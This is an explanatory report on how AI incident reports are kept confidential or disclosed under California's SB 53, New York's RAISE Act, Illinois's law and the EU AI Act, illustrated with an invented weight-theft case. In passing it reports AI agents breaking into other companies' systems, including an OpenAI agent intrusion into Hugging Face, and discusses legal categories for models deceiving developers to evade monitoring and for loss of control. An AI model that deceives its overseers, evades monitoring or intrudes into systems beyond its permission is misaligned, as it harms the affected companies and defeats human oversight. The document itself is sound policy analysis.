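# Confidentiality and delayed disclosure of AI incident reports

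## What AI incident reports are and who might read them

An AI incident report describes something that went wrong with an AI system. The company that built the system usually writes it. The reader may be a government agency, a person harmed by the incident, a competitor, or any member of the public. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require AI companies to report some incidents to the authorities. After a report is filed, someone has to decide who else may read it and how soon.

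### Developers and incidents

Most of the argument concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning (AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

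"Incident" is harder to define. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines it as any event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to consequences such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, infringed rights or lost property. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that they differ on whether to include near misses, which are events that almost caused harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes them, while the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the EU's AI Act count only events that have caused harm. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" rather than defining incidents in general. One of the four, in which a model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, does not require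 anyone to have been harmed.

An event that falls outside the definition of an incident produces no mandatory report, so the choice of definition comes before any choice about secrecy. In 2026, AI agents from the developer OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

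Developers and regulators have several kinds of incident in mind. People misuse models, for instance to write phishing emails or malware. Thieves may steal a model by copying its weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how it responds, and whoever holds a copy can run it without the developer's safeguards. A model can also do harm through its own behaviour, as when an agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks over many steps) enters a computer without permission. When a customer misuses a model, its developer is partly a witness and can take some credit for catching the culprit. After a theft, the developer is the victim. When the model itself misbehaves, the report is evidence about the developer's own product, and this is presumably the kind of report the developer is least keen to publish.

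### Telling the government, and telling anyone else

A report to a government is supposed to let public authorities act. The California legislature wrote in SB 53 that timely reports enable the government to monitor, assess and respond to emerging dangers. These reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or Cal OES. Such channels are still uncommon. The World Internet Conference examined public documents from 24 countries through August 2026 and found relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses in fewer than 30% of them.

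Notifying victims is a separate legal duty. California's long-standing data-breach notification statute requires companies to tell people when their personal information has leaked. Those people need to know what happened to their data, but they don't need most other details of the incident.

Other companies need enough technical information to check their own systems. In a late-2025 survey of company practice, the Future of Life Institute described an information-sharing agreement among Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agreement covers exploitable flaws, attempts to gain unauthorized access to models or manipulate them, and capabilities that could do large-scale harm. The Institute was unsure how much the companies use it.

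The public hears mostly what developers choose to publish. Since February 2024, OpenAI has voluntarily published threat reports describing how people misused its models and how it responded. A company can report an incident to the state without telling the public, or publish a blog post about an event that no law required it to report.

### Recipient, detail, time and form

People who argue over whether incident reports should be "confidential" are often arguing about different things. They may disagree about who receives a report, how much detail it contains, when (if ever) anyone besides the first recipient may see it, or in what form. Those later readers could see the full text, a redacted version, or an aggregate report that combines several incidents and removes the names.

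Take an invented case. On 3 March a developer called Larkfield discovers that an intruder has copied part of the weights of an unreleased model. The intruder came in through a flaw in a storage program that several other AI companies also use, and opened a folder of customer conversations on the way. Larkfield and the state agency might arrive at this arrangement:

| Recipient | Detail | Time | Form |
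|---|---|---|---|
| State agency | Dates, the model, the likely cause, Larkfield's response | 10 March, with a fuller account in May | Full text |
| Maker of the storage program | The flaw, and nothing about the model | 3 March | Full technical note |
| Other AI developers | Traces by which to recognise the same intruder | 5 March | List without Larkfield's name |
| Customers | Which of their conversations the intruder opened | 12 March | Individual letters |
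| The public | The theft and its cause, without the model's name | 1 June, after the repair | Redacted text |
| The legislature | One theft of weights in the past year | The following January | Aggregate report |

Security specialists have names for what several of these rows describe. Notifying the storage company privately and publishing after a fix or a deadline is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The traces sent to other developers are indicators of compromise. Waiting until June to publish is delayed disclosure if a law requires publication and postpones it until then, or an embargo if the parties have only agreed among themselves to keep quiet. The agency's copy is a confidential report as long as the agency keeps it from the public, whether or not the secrecy has an end date.

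The date of publication can change while the recipient, detail and form stay the same. If the agency published the same redacted text on 10 March, attackers would learn the cause of the theft while other companies were still running the faulty program. If it instead held everything back for five years and then released the full text, the release would be of little use by then to attackers or to any developer that had needed a warning.

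Removing names doesn't always hide who a report is about. If the press already knows about the theft at Larkfield, "one theft of weights" is enough to identify the company. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, proposes that standardized reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough for each to hold a sufficient number of reports. The level of detail would then depend on whether the report was for public release, for reproducing the failure or for a court case. Because there are few frontier AI developers, categories broad enough to hide one of them may be too broad to teach a reader anything.

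Even the full text of an incident report can contain little detail, so publishing it might not disclose much. Sidhu and colleagues found no consensus on whether a report should contain enough information to work out the causes of an incident or only flag it for investigation. LaRoche (2026) pointed out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that US state AI laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation follows or what evidence the company must keep.

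### Public-records laws

A report that reaches an agency becomes a government document, and in the United States that affects who can ask for it. Public-records laws presume that anyone may see what the government holds. California's statute describes access to such information as a "fundamental and necessary right" (quoted in Counsel Stack's *California § 7921.000*).

According to the First Amendment Coalition's *California Public Records Act Primer* (2023), an agency has ten calendar days to respond to a records request, with up to fourteen more in unusual circumstances. It must release the record unless an exemption applies. When an exemption covers only part of the record, the agency must release the rest if it can reasonably separate the two.

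A public-records exemption lets an agency refuse a request for records. Some exemptions cover a whole category, such as medical records, and several hundred of them are in other statutes. A catch-all exemption also lets the agency withhold a record if, in the particular case, the public interest in secrecy "clearly outweighs" the public interest in disclosure. Exemptions also differ in how long they last. The exemption for records of pending litigation ends with the lawsuit, while files exempted as part of a law-enforcement investigation stay exempt after the investigation ends.

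These general rules would not reliably keep an AI incident report closed. According to the First Amendment Coalition, the exemption for investigative material depends on a concrete prospect of enforcement, so a report that a company files only to keep the state informed would not automatically qualify. The agency might have to rely on the catch-all exemption, and the company could not know in advance the result of the weighing it requires. A legislature that wants to promise secrecy therefore writes a specific exemption. California's constitution requires the legislature to state what interest the new limit protects and why the limit is necessary. SB 53 includes such a finding, which cites threats to public safety and to the response to an incident.

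The federal Freedom of Information Act works similarly. The Mine Safety and Health Administration's page *What are the categories of exemptions* lists nine exemptions, including those for trade secrets, law-enforcement records and anything that another statute protects. Agencies may withhold information when they reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest that an exemption protects, according to the Defense Health Agency's *FOIA Exemptions*.

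A public-records exemption permits an agency to withhold a record but does not by itself forbid the agency to publish it, although another law might. Public-records law governs only the agency's copy, so Larkfield could put its own report online the day after filing it.

### Reasons for secrecy and for publication

Attackers read published reports, and a description of an unrepaired flaw shows them what to exploit. A report may also reveal trade secrets, such as how a company trains or guards its models. Companies that expect their reports to be published may leave out details or report nothing. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a case where fear of exposing intellectual property led to under-reporting. Early release can also spoil an investigation by showing a suspect what the investigators know.

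Publishing a report can warn people who would not have been notified privately, including users of another company's product with the same flaw. Outside researchers can check the developer's explanation against their own evidence. Voters, journalists and courts can hold the developer to account, along with any agency that received a report and did nothing. Engineers elsewhere can learn from the failure, though they need many incidents, classified in a common way, to find recurring causes.

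These reasons affect different decisions about what to disclose, when, and to whom. The worry about attackers is mostly about how much detail is released and when. It weakens once the flaw is repaired, whereas a trade secret may keep its value for years. Other companies can receive warnings privately, but the public needs published information to scrutinize the agency.

### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

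Much of the current American law on the subject goes back to SB 1047, a broader California bill on frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, to lead a study of how the state should govern the technology. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out on 17 June 2025. It set out principles under the motto "trust but verify" and took no position on any particular bill.

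Bommasani and colleagues devoted one chapter to adverse event reporting, a term from public health, where one example is the federal register of reactions after vaccination. They wrote that a reporting system must specify which events count, what a report contains, who must or may file one, and who receives information about single events or overall statistics. They recommended starting with a narrow, clearly defined set of harms and widening it as reports came in, because overly broad criteria elsewhere had sometimes produced so many irrelevant reports that the useful ones were hard to find. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. Agencies would need staff to read the reports, and the cost could be considerable. The federal cybersecurity agency's mandatory scheme is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years.

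The report recommended that incident reports could be confidential to the government to protect proprietary information, and that agencies with relevant expertise should have access to them. It added that it "could be worth" letting an agency share anonymized findings with other companies that would benefit. These recommendations reflected a concern about under-reporting. The report cited low compliance even with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions, and suggested safe harbors (protection from penalties) or other incentives. It also cited the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the federal aviation regulator and which collects confidential reports. The vaccine evidence shows that a legal duty alone does not ensure reporting, but it does not show whether confidentiality would increase it.

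The chapter gives no date or event after which a confidential incident report should become public. The authors' chapter on transparency does address timing. It separates general information about risks, which companies can publish without undermining security, from details of concrete vulnerabilities, which should go first to those who can repair them and only later to a wider audience. It also argues that AI companies were so far from the best attainable balance between openness and secrecy that they could become more open with little or no harm to security or trade secrets. This is more plausible for general information than for incident reports, which are often useful because of their specific details.

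Legislation soon followed the report. On 9 July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was expanding SB 53 based on the working group's recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the bill as an attempt to implement them. The enacted law exempts incident reports from the public-records law and provides for yearly anonymized summaries. New York and Illinois then adopted similar frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which Cuéllar also co-wrote, reviewed California's law in November 2026 and still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents as one of the remaining tasks.

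## How California's SB 53 handles a report

SB 53 added a chapter to California's Business and Professions Code. Section 22757.13 of that chapter contains most of the rules on incident reports. It covers what developers must file, how quickly, and who may see a report afterwards. Governor Newsom signed the bill (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in 2026.

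### Which events count

The duty to report applies to every frontier developer, including those below the $500 million revenue line. It covers critical safety incidents involving the developer's frontier models, and the statute lists four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm resulting from the materialization of a "catastrophic risk";
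- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The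 definition excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

These thresholds are high. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a danger to 49 people is not a catastrophic risk, and a danger to hundreds might not be one either if they would die in separate incidents. It is also unclear whether a catastrophic risk would have "materialized" if a customer used a model's expert help to make a weapon that could have killed hundreds but killed 40. The categories for theft of weights and loss of control would not apply, since the model did what the customer wanted.

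Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. Larkfield, the invented company whose weights an intruder copied, would have had no duty to tell California about the theft, because nobody died or was hurt. The theft would become reportable if the thief later used the copy in an attack that injured someone, but that would be too late for an early warning. Even for deception, the developer has to judge whether its model's behaviour shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and the developer may be the only party that has seen the behaviour.

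### Filing the report

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If a developer fails to notice a model's misbehaviour for four months, the 15 days begin when it discovers the incident. Section 22757.13 does not require developers to look for incidents, but another part of the chapter comes close to requiring this of large frontier developers. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents.

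The reporting form has to include four fields:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

If an agent that Larkfield was testing caused an injury, the company could write: "On 3 March an agent in internal testing placed false orders with a medical supplier, and a patient was injured as a result. This is loss of control causing bodily injury." Those two sentences would fill all four fields. The statute does not require the model's name, the cause, the repair or any evidence, which is part of the gap that LaRoche described. The four fields are a minimum, so Cal OES could presumably ask for more. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to.

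A report as short as Larkfield's would contain almost nothing an attacker could use, though it could still embarrass the company. The security argument for secrecy therefore holds only if developers write more than the law requires, or if Cal OES asks follow-up questions and keeps the answers.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours of discovering the danger. The disclosure must go to an appropriate authority, such as a law-enforcement or public-safety agency with jurisdiction, but not necessarily to Cal OES. The statute does not specify whether the developer must also file the ordinary report within 15 days, although a cautious lawyer would advise it.

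On its web page for the reporting portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, Cal OES invites developers and members of the public to "confidentially submit" reports of critical safety incidents. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. The section of SB 53 on these reports sets no deadline for the review and does not require the agency to reply, investigate or act. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that Cal OES lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour.

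The Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation when a large frontier developer fails to report an incident. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the chapter sets no fine for ignoring it. The Institute explains that the law also protects employees from retaliation if they tell the authorities that their company has failed to report an incident.

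Under SB 53, Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares its intent to follow the designated federal rules complies with SB 53 by meeting them, even if they require no report to California. Federal law would then govern who could read the report.

### What the public-records exemption does

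Subdivision (f) of section 22757.13 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act. The exemption doesn't expire on any date or after any event, such as a repair or the close of an investigation, so Cal OES could refuse a request in 2056 for a report from 2026.

In its findings, the legislature gave two reasons for the exemption, public safety and the response to an incident. A response usually no longer needs protection once it is over. Some threats to public safety last longer, for instance when a report describes a weakness that nobody can fully repair. Neither reason requires a permanent exemption for every report. Elsewhere in the act, the legislature found that mandatory reporting was needed to give the government "and the public" timely and accurate information.

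The exemption applies to "a report of a critical safety incident submitted to the Office of Emergency Services", which leaves gaps. It doesn't cover an urgent disclosure to a county sheriff under the 24-hour rule, so the sheriff might need a general exemption, such as the one for investigations, to withhold it from the public. If Larkfield volunteered a report of its stolen weights, a journalist could argue that the theft was not a critical safety incident and so the exemption did not apply. A developer might therefore hesitate to volunteer reports of incidents that fall outside the law's narrow definition.

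Like other public-records exemptions, subdivision (f) lets Cal OES refuse a request for a report but does not forbid the agency to publish one. No other clause in the section expressly forbids it either. Under nearby provisions, Cal OES "shall not" include certain information in its yearly summary and must restrict access to reports on internal use. Because the legislature wrote no similar express limit for ordinary incident reports, the agency seems to keep some discretion to publish them.

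The section can also reasonably be read to bar Cal OES from publishing full incident reports. It lists the bodies to which the agency may send them, and the public is not among them. It would also be odd to require the agency to strip trade secrets from a yearly summary but let it publish the full reports behind that summary. Other laws on trade secrets or personal data could also block publication of particular passages. The text does not settle the question, but Cal OES is unlikely to publish a report against a developer's wishes because the portal offers confidential submission.

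The Attorney General or Cal OES may transmit incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but neither is required to. When sending a report, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity and national security, though they may still send a report that carries such risks. SB 53 exempts reports only from California's public-records law, so the federal Freedom of Information Act would govern any copy in a federal agency's files.

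The list of recipients does not include other AI companies. Bommasani and colleagues had suggested that an agency might share anonymized findings with companies that would benefit, but section 22757.13 contains no procedure for this. If Larkfield reported a flaw in software that its competitors also used, Cal OES would have no instruction to warn them. Unlike the federal cyber-incident law CIRCIA, the section also places no limit on using a report against the company that filed it.

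The section does not stop a developer from publishing its own report, or a fuller account, at any time. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. Employees have less freedom, because SB 53 protects them only when they take concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and not when they go to newspapers.

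The rules differ for documents that developers must publish, such as safety frameworks and the transparency reports that accompany new models. A developer may redact these to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Readers of a redacted framework can therefore see that something is missing and ask about it, but they have no similar way to learn that an incident report exists.

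### The yearly summary

The public is supposed to learn about incidents from an aggregate report that Cal OES must produce each year, starting on 1 January 2027. The report must give anonymized information about the critical safety incidents the agency has reviewed since the last one. It must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, and anything that another law prohibits the agency from disclosing. Cal OES sends the report to the Legislature and the Governor. The section does not expressly require the agency to post it online, but the public-records exemption does not cover it, so anyone could request a copy.

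Because the summary counts incidents by the date of review, an incident can take more than a year to appear in it. Suppose a developer discovers an incident on 10 December 2027 and reports it on 25 December, and Cal OES finishes its review in mid-January 2028, after that month's summary has gone out. The incident will first appear in the January 2029 summary, almost 13 months after its discovery, without the developer's name.

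Removing the developer's name may not hide its identity. Suppose California has five frontier developers, and in one year Cal OES reviews one incident from each of two of them. In one, loss of control of a model led to an injury, and in the other, a model deceived its developer. The summary gives those facts but no names. A reader who knows nothing else has five candidates for the injury and four remaining for the deception, or 20 possible pairings.

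But newspapers covered the injury at Larkfield in April, which cuts the 20 pairings to four. Larkfield is no longer anonymous, and readers will assume that anything the summary adds about the injury is about Larkfield. If the summary also mentions that the deception happened during internal use, and everyone in the industry knows that only Ashby and Corrow were running unreleased models at the time, only those two remain as candidates for the deception. Ashby knows that it reported nothing, so it knows the company was Corrow. A journalist could find out by calling the four companies, since three of them can truthfully deny it and SB 53 does not stop them.

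Cal OES could protect Corrow by reporting only that it had reviewed two incidents. Readers would learn that there had been an incident besides the one in the newspapers, but not what went wrong in it.

As of 26 January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI qualified as a large frontier developer. The number has probably grown since, as companies train with more computing power. If there were only two developers, one that had filed nothing would know that any developer's report in the summary came from the other.

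No aggregate report had come due by early December 2026. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, listed yearly due dates from 2027 to 2038 and no filings as of August 2026. The first aggregate report will show how much detail Cal OES thinks it can safely give, if it has received any incident reports to summarize.

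### Stricter secrecy for internal-use risk summaries

Developers often use their newest models inside the company for months before releasing them. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. Unlike incident reports, these summaries describe what might go wrong.

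The secrecy rules for the summaries are stricter. Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to staff with a specific need to know and to protect the summaries from unauthorized access. The section does not expressly permit sharing them with other public bodies, and the yearly aggregate report does not cover them. The table compares the summaries with incident reports and with employee reports made under SB 53's whistleblower rules.

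| | Incident reports | Internal-use risk summaries | Employee reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Frontier developer or member of the public | Large frontier developer | Employee who works on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| State recipient | Cal OES | Cal OES | Attorney General |
| Public-records exemption | Yes, with no end date | Yes, with no end date | Yes, with no end date |
| Express need-to-know limit | Only, perhaps, if related to internal use | Yes | No |
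| Express permission to send to other public bodies | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly anonymized summary | From January 2027 | No | From January 2027 |

The "perhaps" in the table comes from the wording of the need-to-know rule, which applies to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models". The rule is in the subdivision on risk summaries, so the legislature may have meant only those. Read literally, though, it would also cover an incident report in which the developer had marked the incident as associated with internal use, and tests of unreleased models can produce such incidents. Cal OES would then have to guard these reports more closely than other incident reports, and it would be much harder to argue that the agency could choose to publish them.

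### How the bill changed in 2025

The July 2025 version of the bill required considerably more disclosure than the version the Governor signed in September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed both. Its *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 16 July, describes a bill under which developers would report to the Attorney General. Any unauthorized access to a model's weights would have counted as a critical safety incident, whether or not it hurt anyone, so Larkfield would have had to report the theft of its weights. Loss of control would also have counted if it caused financial damage, as would a model deceiving its developer, even if no one showed that this increased catastrophic risk.

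The July bill also required developers to publish on their websites their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, instead of keeping these assessments confidential as they are now.

At the July hearing, the committee proposed amendments that drew on the recommendations of Bommasani and colleagues. One added the 24-hour duty to report imminent threats, and another directed the Attorney General to publish a yearly anonymized summary of incident and whistleblower reports. The enacted law has Cal OES "produce" the incident summary and "transmit" it to the Legislature and the Governor, which is slightly weaker than an instruction to publish.

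The bill was nearly in its final form by the second analysis, for a hearing on 11 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that amendments had narrowed the bill in several significant ways "to address opposition concerns". They limited certain categories of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm, made the internal-use assessments confidential, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Another change broadened the bill by lowering the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50.

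The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two industry groups, opposed the bill. Three others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless amended, while the AI developer Anthropic supported it. The committee noted that the September amendments had gone into print only late the week before, so some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the law became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

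The committee's list of concessions leaves out the reporting system's move from the Attorney General to Cal OES. The system has the same purpose in the analyses from before and after the move, to make sure that severe or high-risk events are "tracked and addressed in a timely manner". An emergency agency may be better placed to respond to a danger in progress. Companies may also write more freely to an agency that cannot sue them, but that benefit is limited because Cal OES can pass reports to other state agencies and the Attorney General still enforces the law.

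The narrowing left the enacted text inconsistent. SB 53's whistleblower provisions are in the Labor Code and have their own definition of a critical safety incident, which includes unauthorized access to weights that results in loss of or damage to property. The definition that governs companies' reports requires death or bodily injury. The theft at Larkfield could be a critical safety incident under the whistleblower provisions but not under the reporting provisions.

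### Proposals from August to November 2026

In 2026 several developers, including OpenAI, disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. OpenAI's incident, an intrusion into Hugging Face, had not met SB 53's reporting threshold. On 21 August OpenAI called for California to amend the law, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

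Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, wrote that OpenAI wanted the law to require more than reporting. The proposal would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or gaining access to confidential information, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez mentioned no proposal to change who may read incident reports.

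A monitoring duty could still affect reporting a great deal. The 15-day period begins when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly will discover and report fewer incidents. Monitoring would not help with incidents that fall outside the definition. It would also cost money, and Darren Kimura, head of the AI-control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the expense could shield established companies from smaller competitors, though he accepted that such protections might be needed anyway.

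Newsom addressed the definition of critical safety incidents on 18 September in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). He told the state's Government Operations Agency to consult Cal OES and national experts and to send him recommendations by 16 November. One item was to update the definition to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", covering those that large frontier developers had recently reported. The order does not address whether incident reports should stay secret, and it could not change the definition by itself. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology reviews some definitions each year, but only those that determine which models and developers the law covers, not which incidents they must report.

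The Carnegie Endowment's implementation report followed on 10 November. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that certain early design choices would shape how California manages AI risk for years. One of these is how officials triage incident information, or sort reports and decide which need attention first. The report also called for the government to get sufficient information on serious incidents. Both points concern what officials receive and how they handle it, not what the public learns. Michael Chen, a member of the writing group, has since joined Cal OES, the agency that will have to make some of these choices.

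Newsom released the state's recommendations on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists a proposal to "expand safety incident reporting" and require companies to develop verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models. The announcement does not specify which further incidents developers would report, what the reports would contain, or who could read them. Other recommendations would let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors.

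Governor-elect Xavier Becerra pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If the Legislature widens the definition of a critical safety incident but leaves subdivision (f) unchanged, Cal OES will receive more reports and can still refuse every request to see one. The yearly summary might improve, though, because if the agency had 30 incidents to combine, it could describe causes and patterns with less risk of identifying a company.

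## Reporting and secrecy rules in New York, Illinois, the European Union and Washington

New York and Illinois both adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident unchanged, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. A theft of weights that injures nobody, like the one at Larkfield, is therefore no more reportable there than in California. The two states' laws differ from SB 53 mainly in how soon a report is due and with whom it may then be shared. The European Union defines reportable events more broadly and expects a much longer report.

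### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will report incidents to a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, using a form with the same four fields as California's.

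The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough for "a reasonable belief" that one has, so a company with good grounds for suspicion can't wait for its own investigation to finish. Both states require developers to report imminent danger within 24 hours.

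New York's public-records law does not apply to these reports, and the exemption has no end date. The exemption also covers any copy the office sends to another government body. This protects copies held by other New York agencies, but a New York statute cannot change the records law of another state or of the federal government.

New York's office has more freedom to pass reports on than Cal OES does. It may send them at its discretion to "other governmental entities", which the act does not list. It must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General, who can sue for penalties. The office "may" consider risks to trade secrets and security before it sends a report, while California's agencies must "strongly consider" them. It may also pass on large developers' regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. California guards these summaries more closely than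 incident reports.

The records exemption for those summaries appears to contain a drafting error. It covers reports made under section 1421 of the act, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably apply the exemption despite the error, though someone requesting a summary could use it to challenge the exemption.

From 1 January 2028, the office must produce a yearly aggregate report for the Governor and legislative leaders. As in California, the act doesn't require the office to post the report online, but anyone could request a copy.

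The act also has a rulemaking clause with no counterpart in SB 53's reporting section. Under this clause, the office may consider additional "reporting or publication requirements" to promote safety and transparency, possibly covering post-incident information. The office might therefore be able to make developers publish an account of an incident once it is over, without new legislation. A developer's objection that such a rule would defeat the act's secrecy provision would probably fail, because the provision covers only the copy that the office holds, not the developer's own account.

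### Illinois's SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law on 6 July 2026, the Springfield Business Journal reported, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that it has occurred. The report goes to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General, and both must review it.

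Sending every report to the Attorney General gives it directly to the official who can sue the company. California's legislature moved away from that arrangement in 2025. In both Illinois and New York, a large developer that fails to report risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

Illinois exempts incident reports from its Freedom of Information Act with no end date. Either recipient of a report may send it to the legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering the same risks as in California. The summaries on internal use are for staff with "a specific need to know". The act has no clause that expressly permits the state to send these summaries elsewhere.

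The act also encourages developers to report incidents with less powerful models, but those reports may be open to records requests. The exemption covers reports of a "critical safety incident", and the definition of that term refers to frontier models.

Illinois's first aggregate report is not due until 1 January 2029, two years after the reporting duty begins, but the public may learn something sooner from audits. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor each year to check, among other things, whether they follow their own safety frameworks, which must cover the response to critical safety incidents. Suppose a developer promised in its framework to shut down a misbehaving agent within an hour but took a week. If the auditor judged that a material deviation, the auditor would have to describe it in the audit report, and the developer would have to publish the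 report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

### Serious incidents in the European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the European market, to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and where applicable to national authorities.

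The Act gives no number of days for this duty. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) does, for companies that sign it. The law firm act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, explains that the Code is voluntary but that the Commission accepts it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories must send a first report within these periods, except in exceptional circumstances:

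- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

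The first report must give the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the available material on the model's involvement, the company's response and any recommendations to the authorities. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution and adds a root-cause analysis, including the inputs that led to the harmful output and any safeguards that failed. If the company does not yet have some of the required information, it must record what is missing.

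The security argument for keeping a European final report confidential is much stronger than it is for the two-sentence report California requires at minimum, because the European report might show an attacker how to repeat the incident.

The five-day rule would cover the theft at Larkfield if the stolen model were already on the European market, but the model was unreleased, and it is unclear whether the law applies to such models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the Article 55 duties apply once a company places a model on the market, while the Code refers to incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face, which California did not count, was reportable in Europe but that future incidents may not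 be. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over intrusions by their agents, and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these intrusions.

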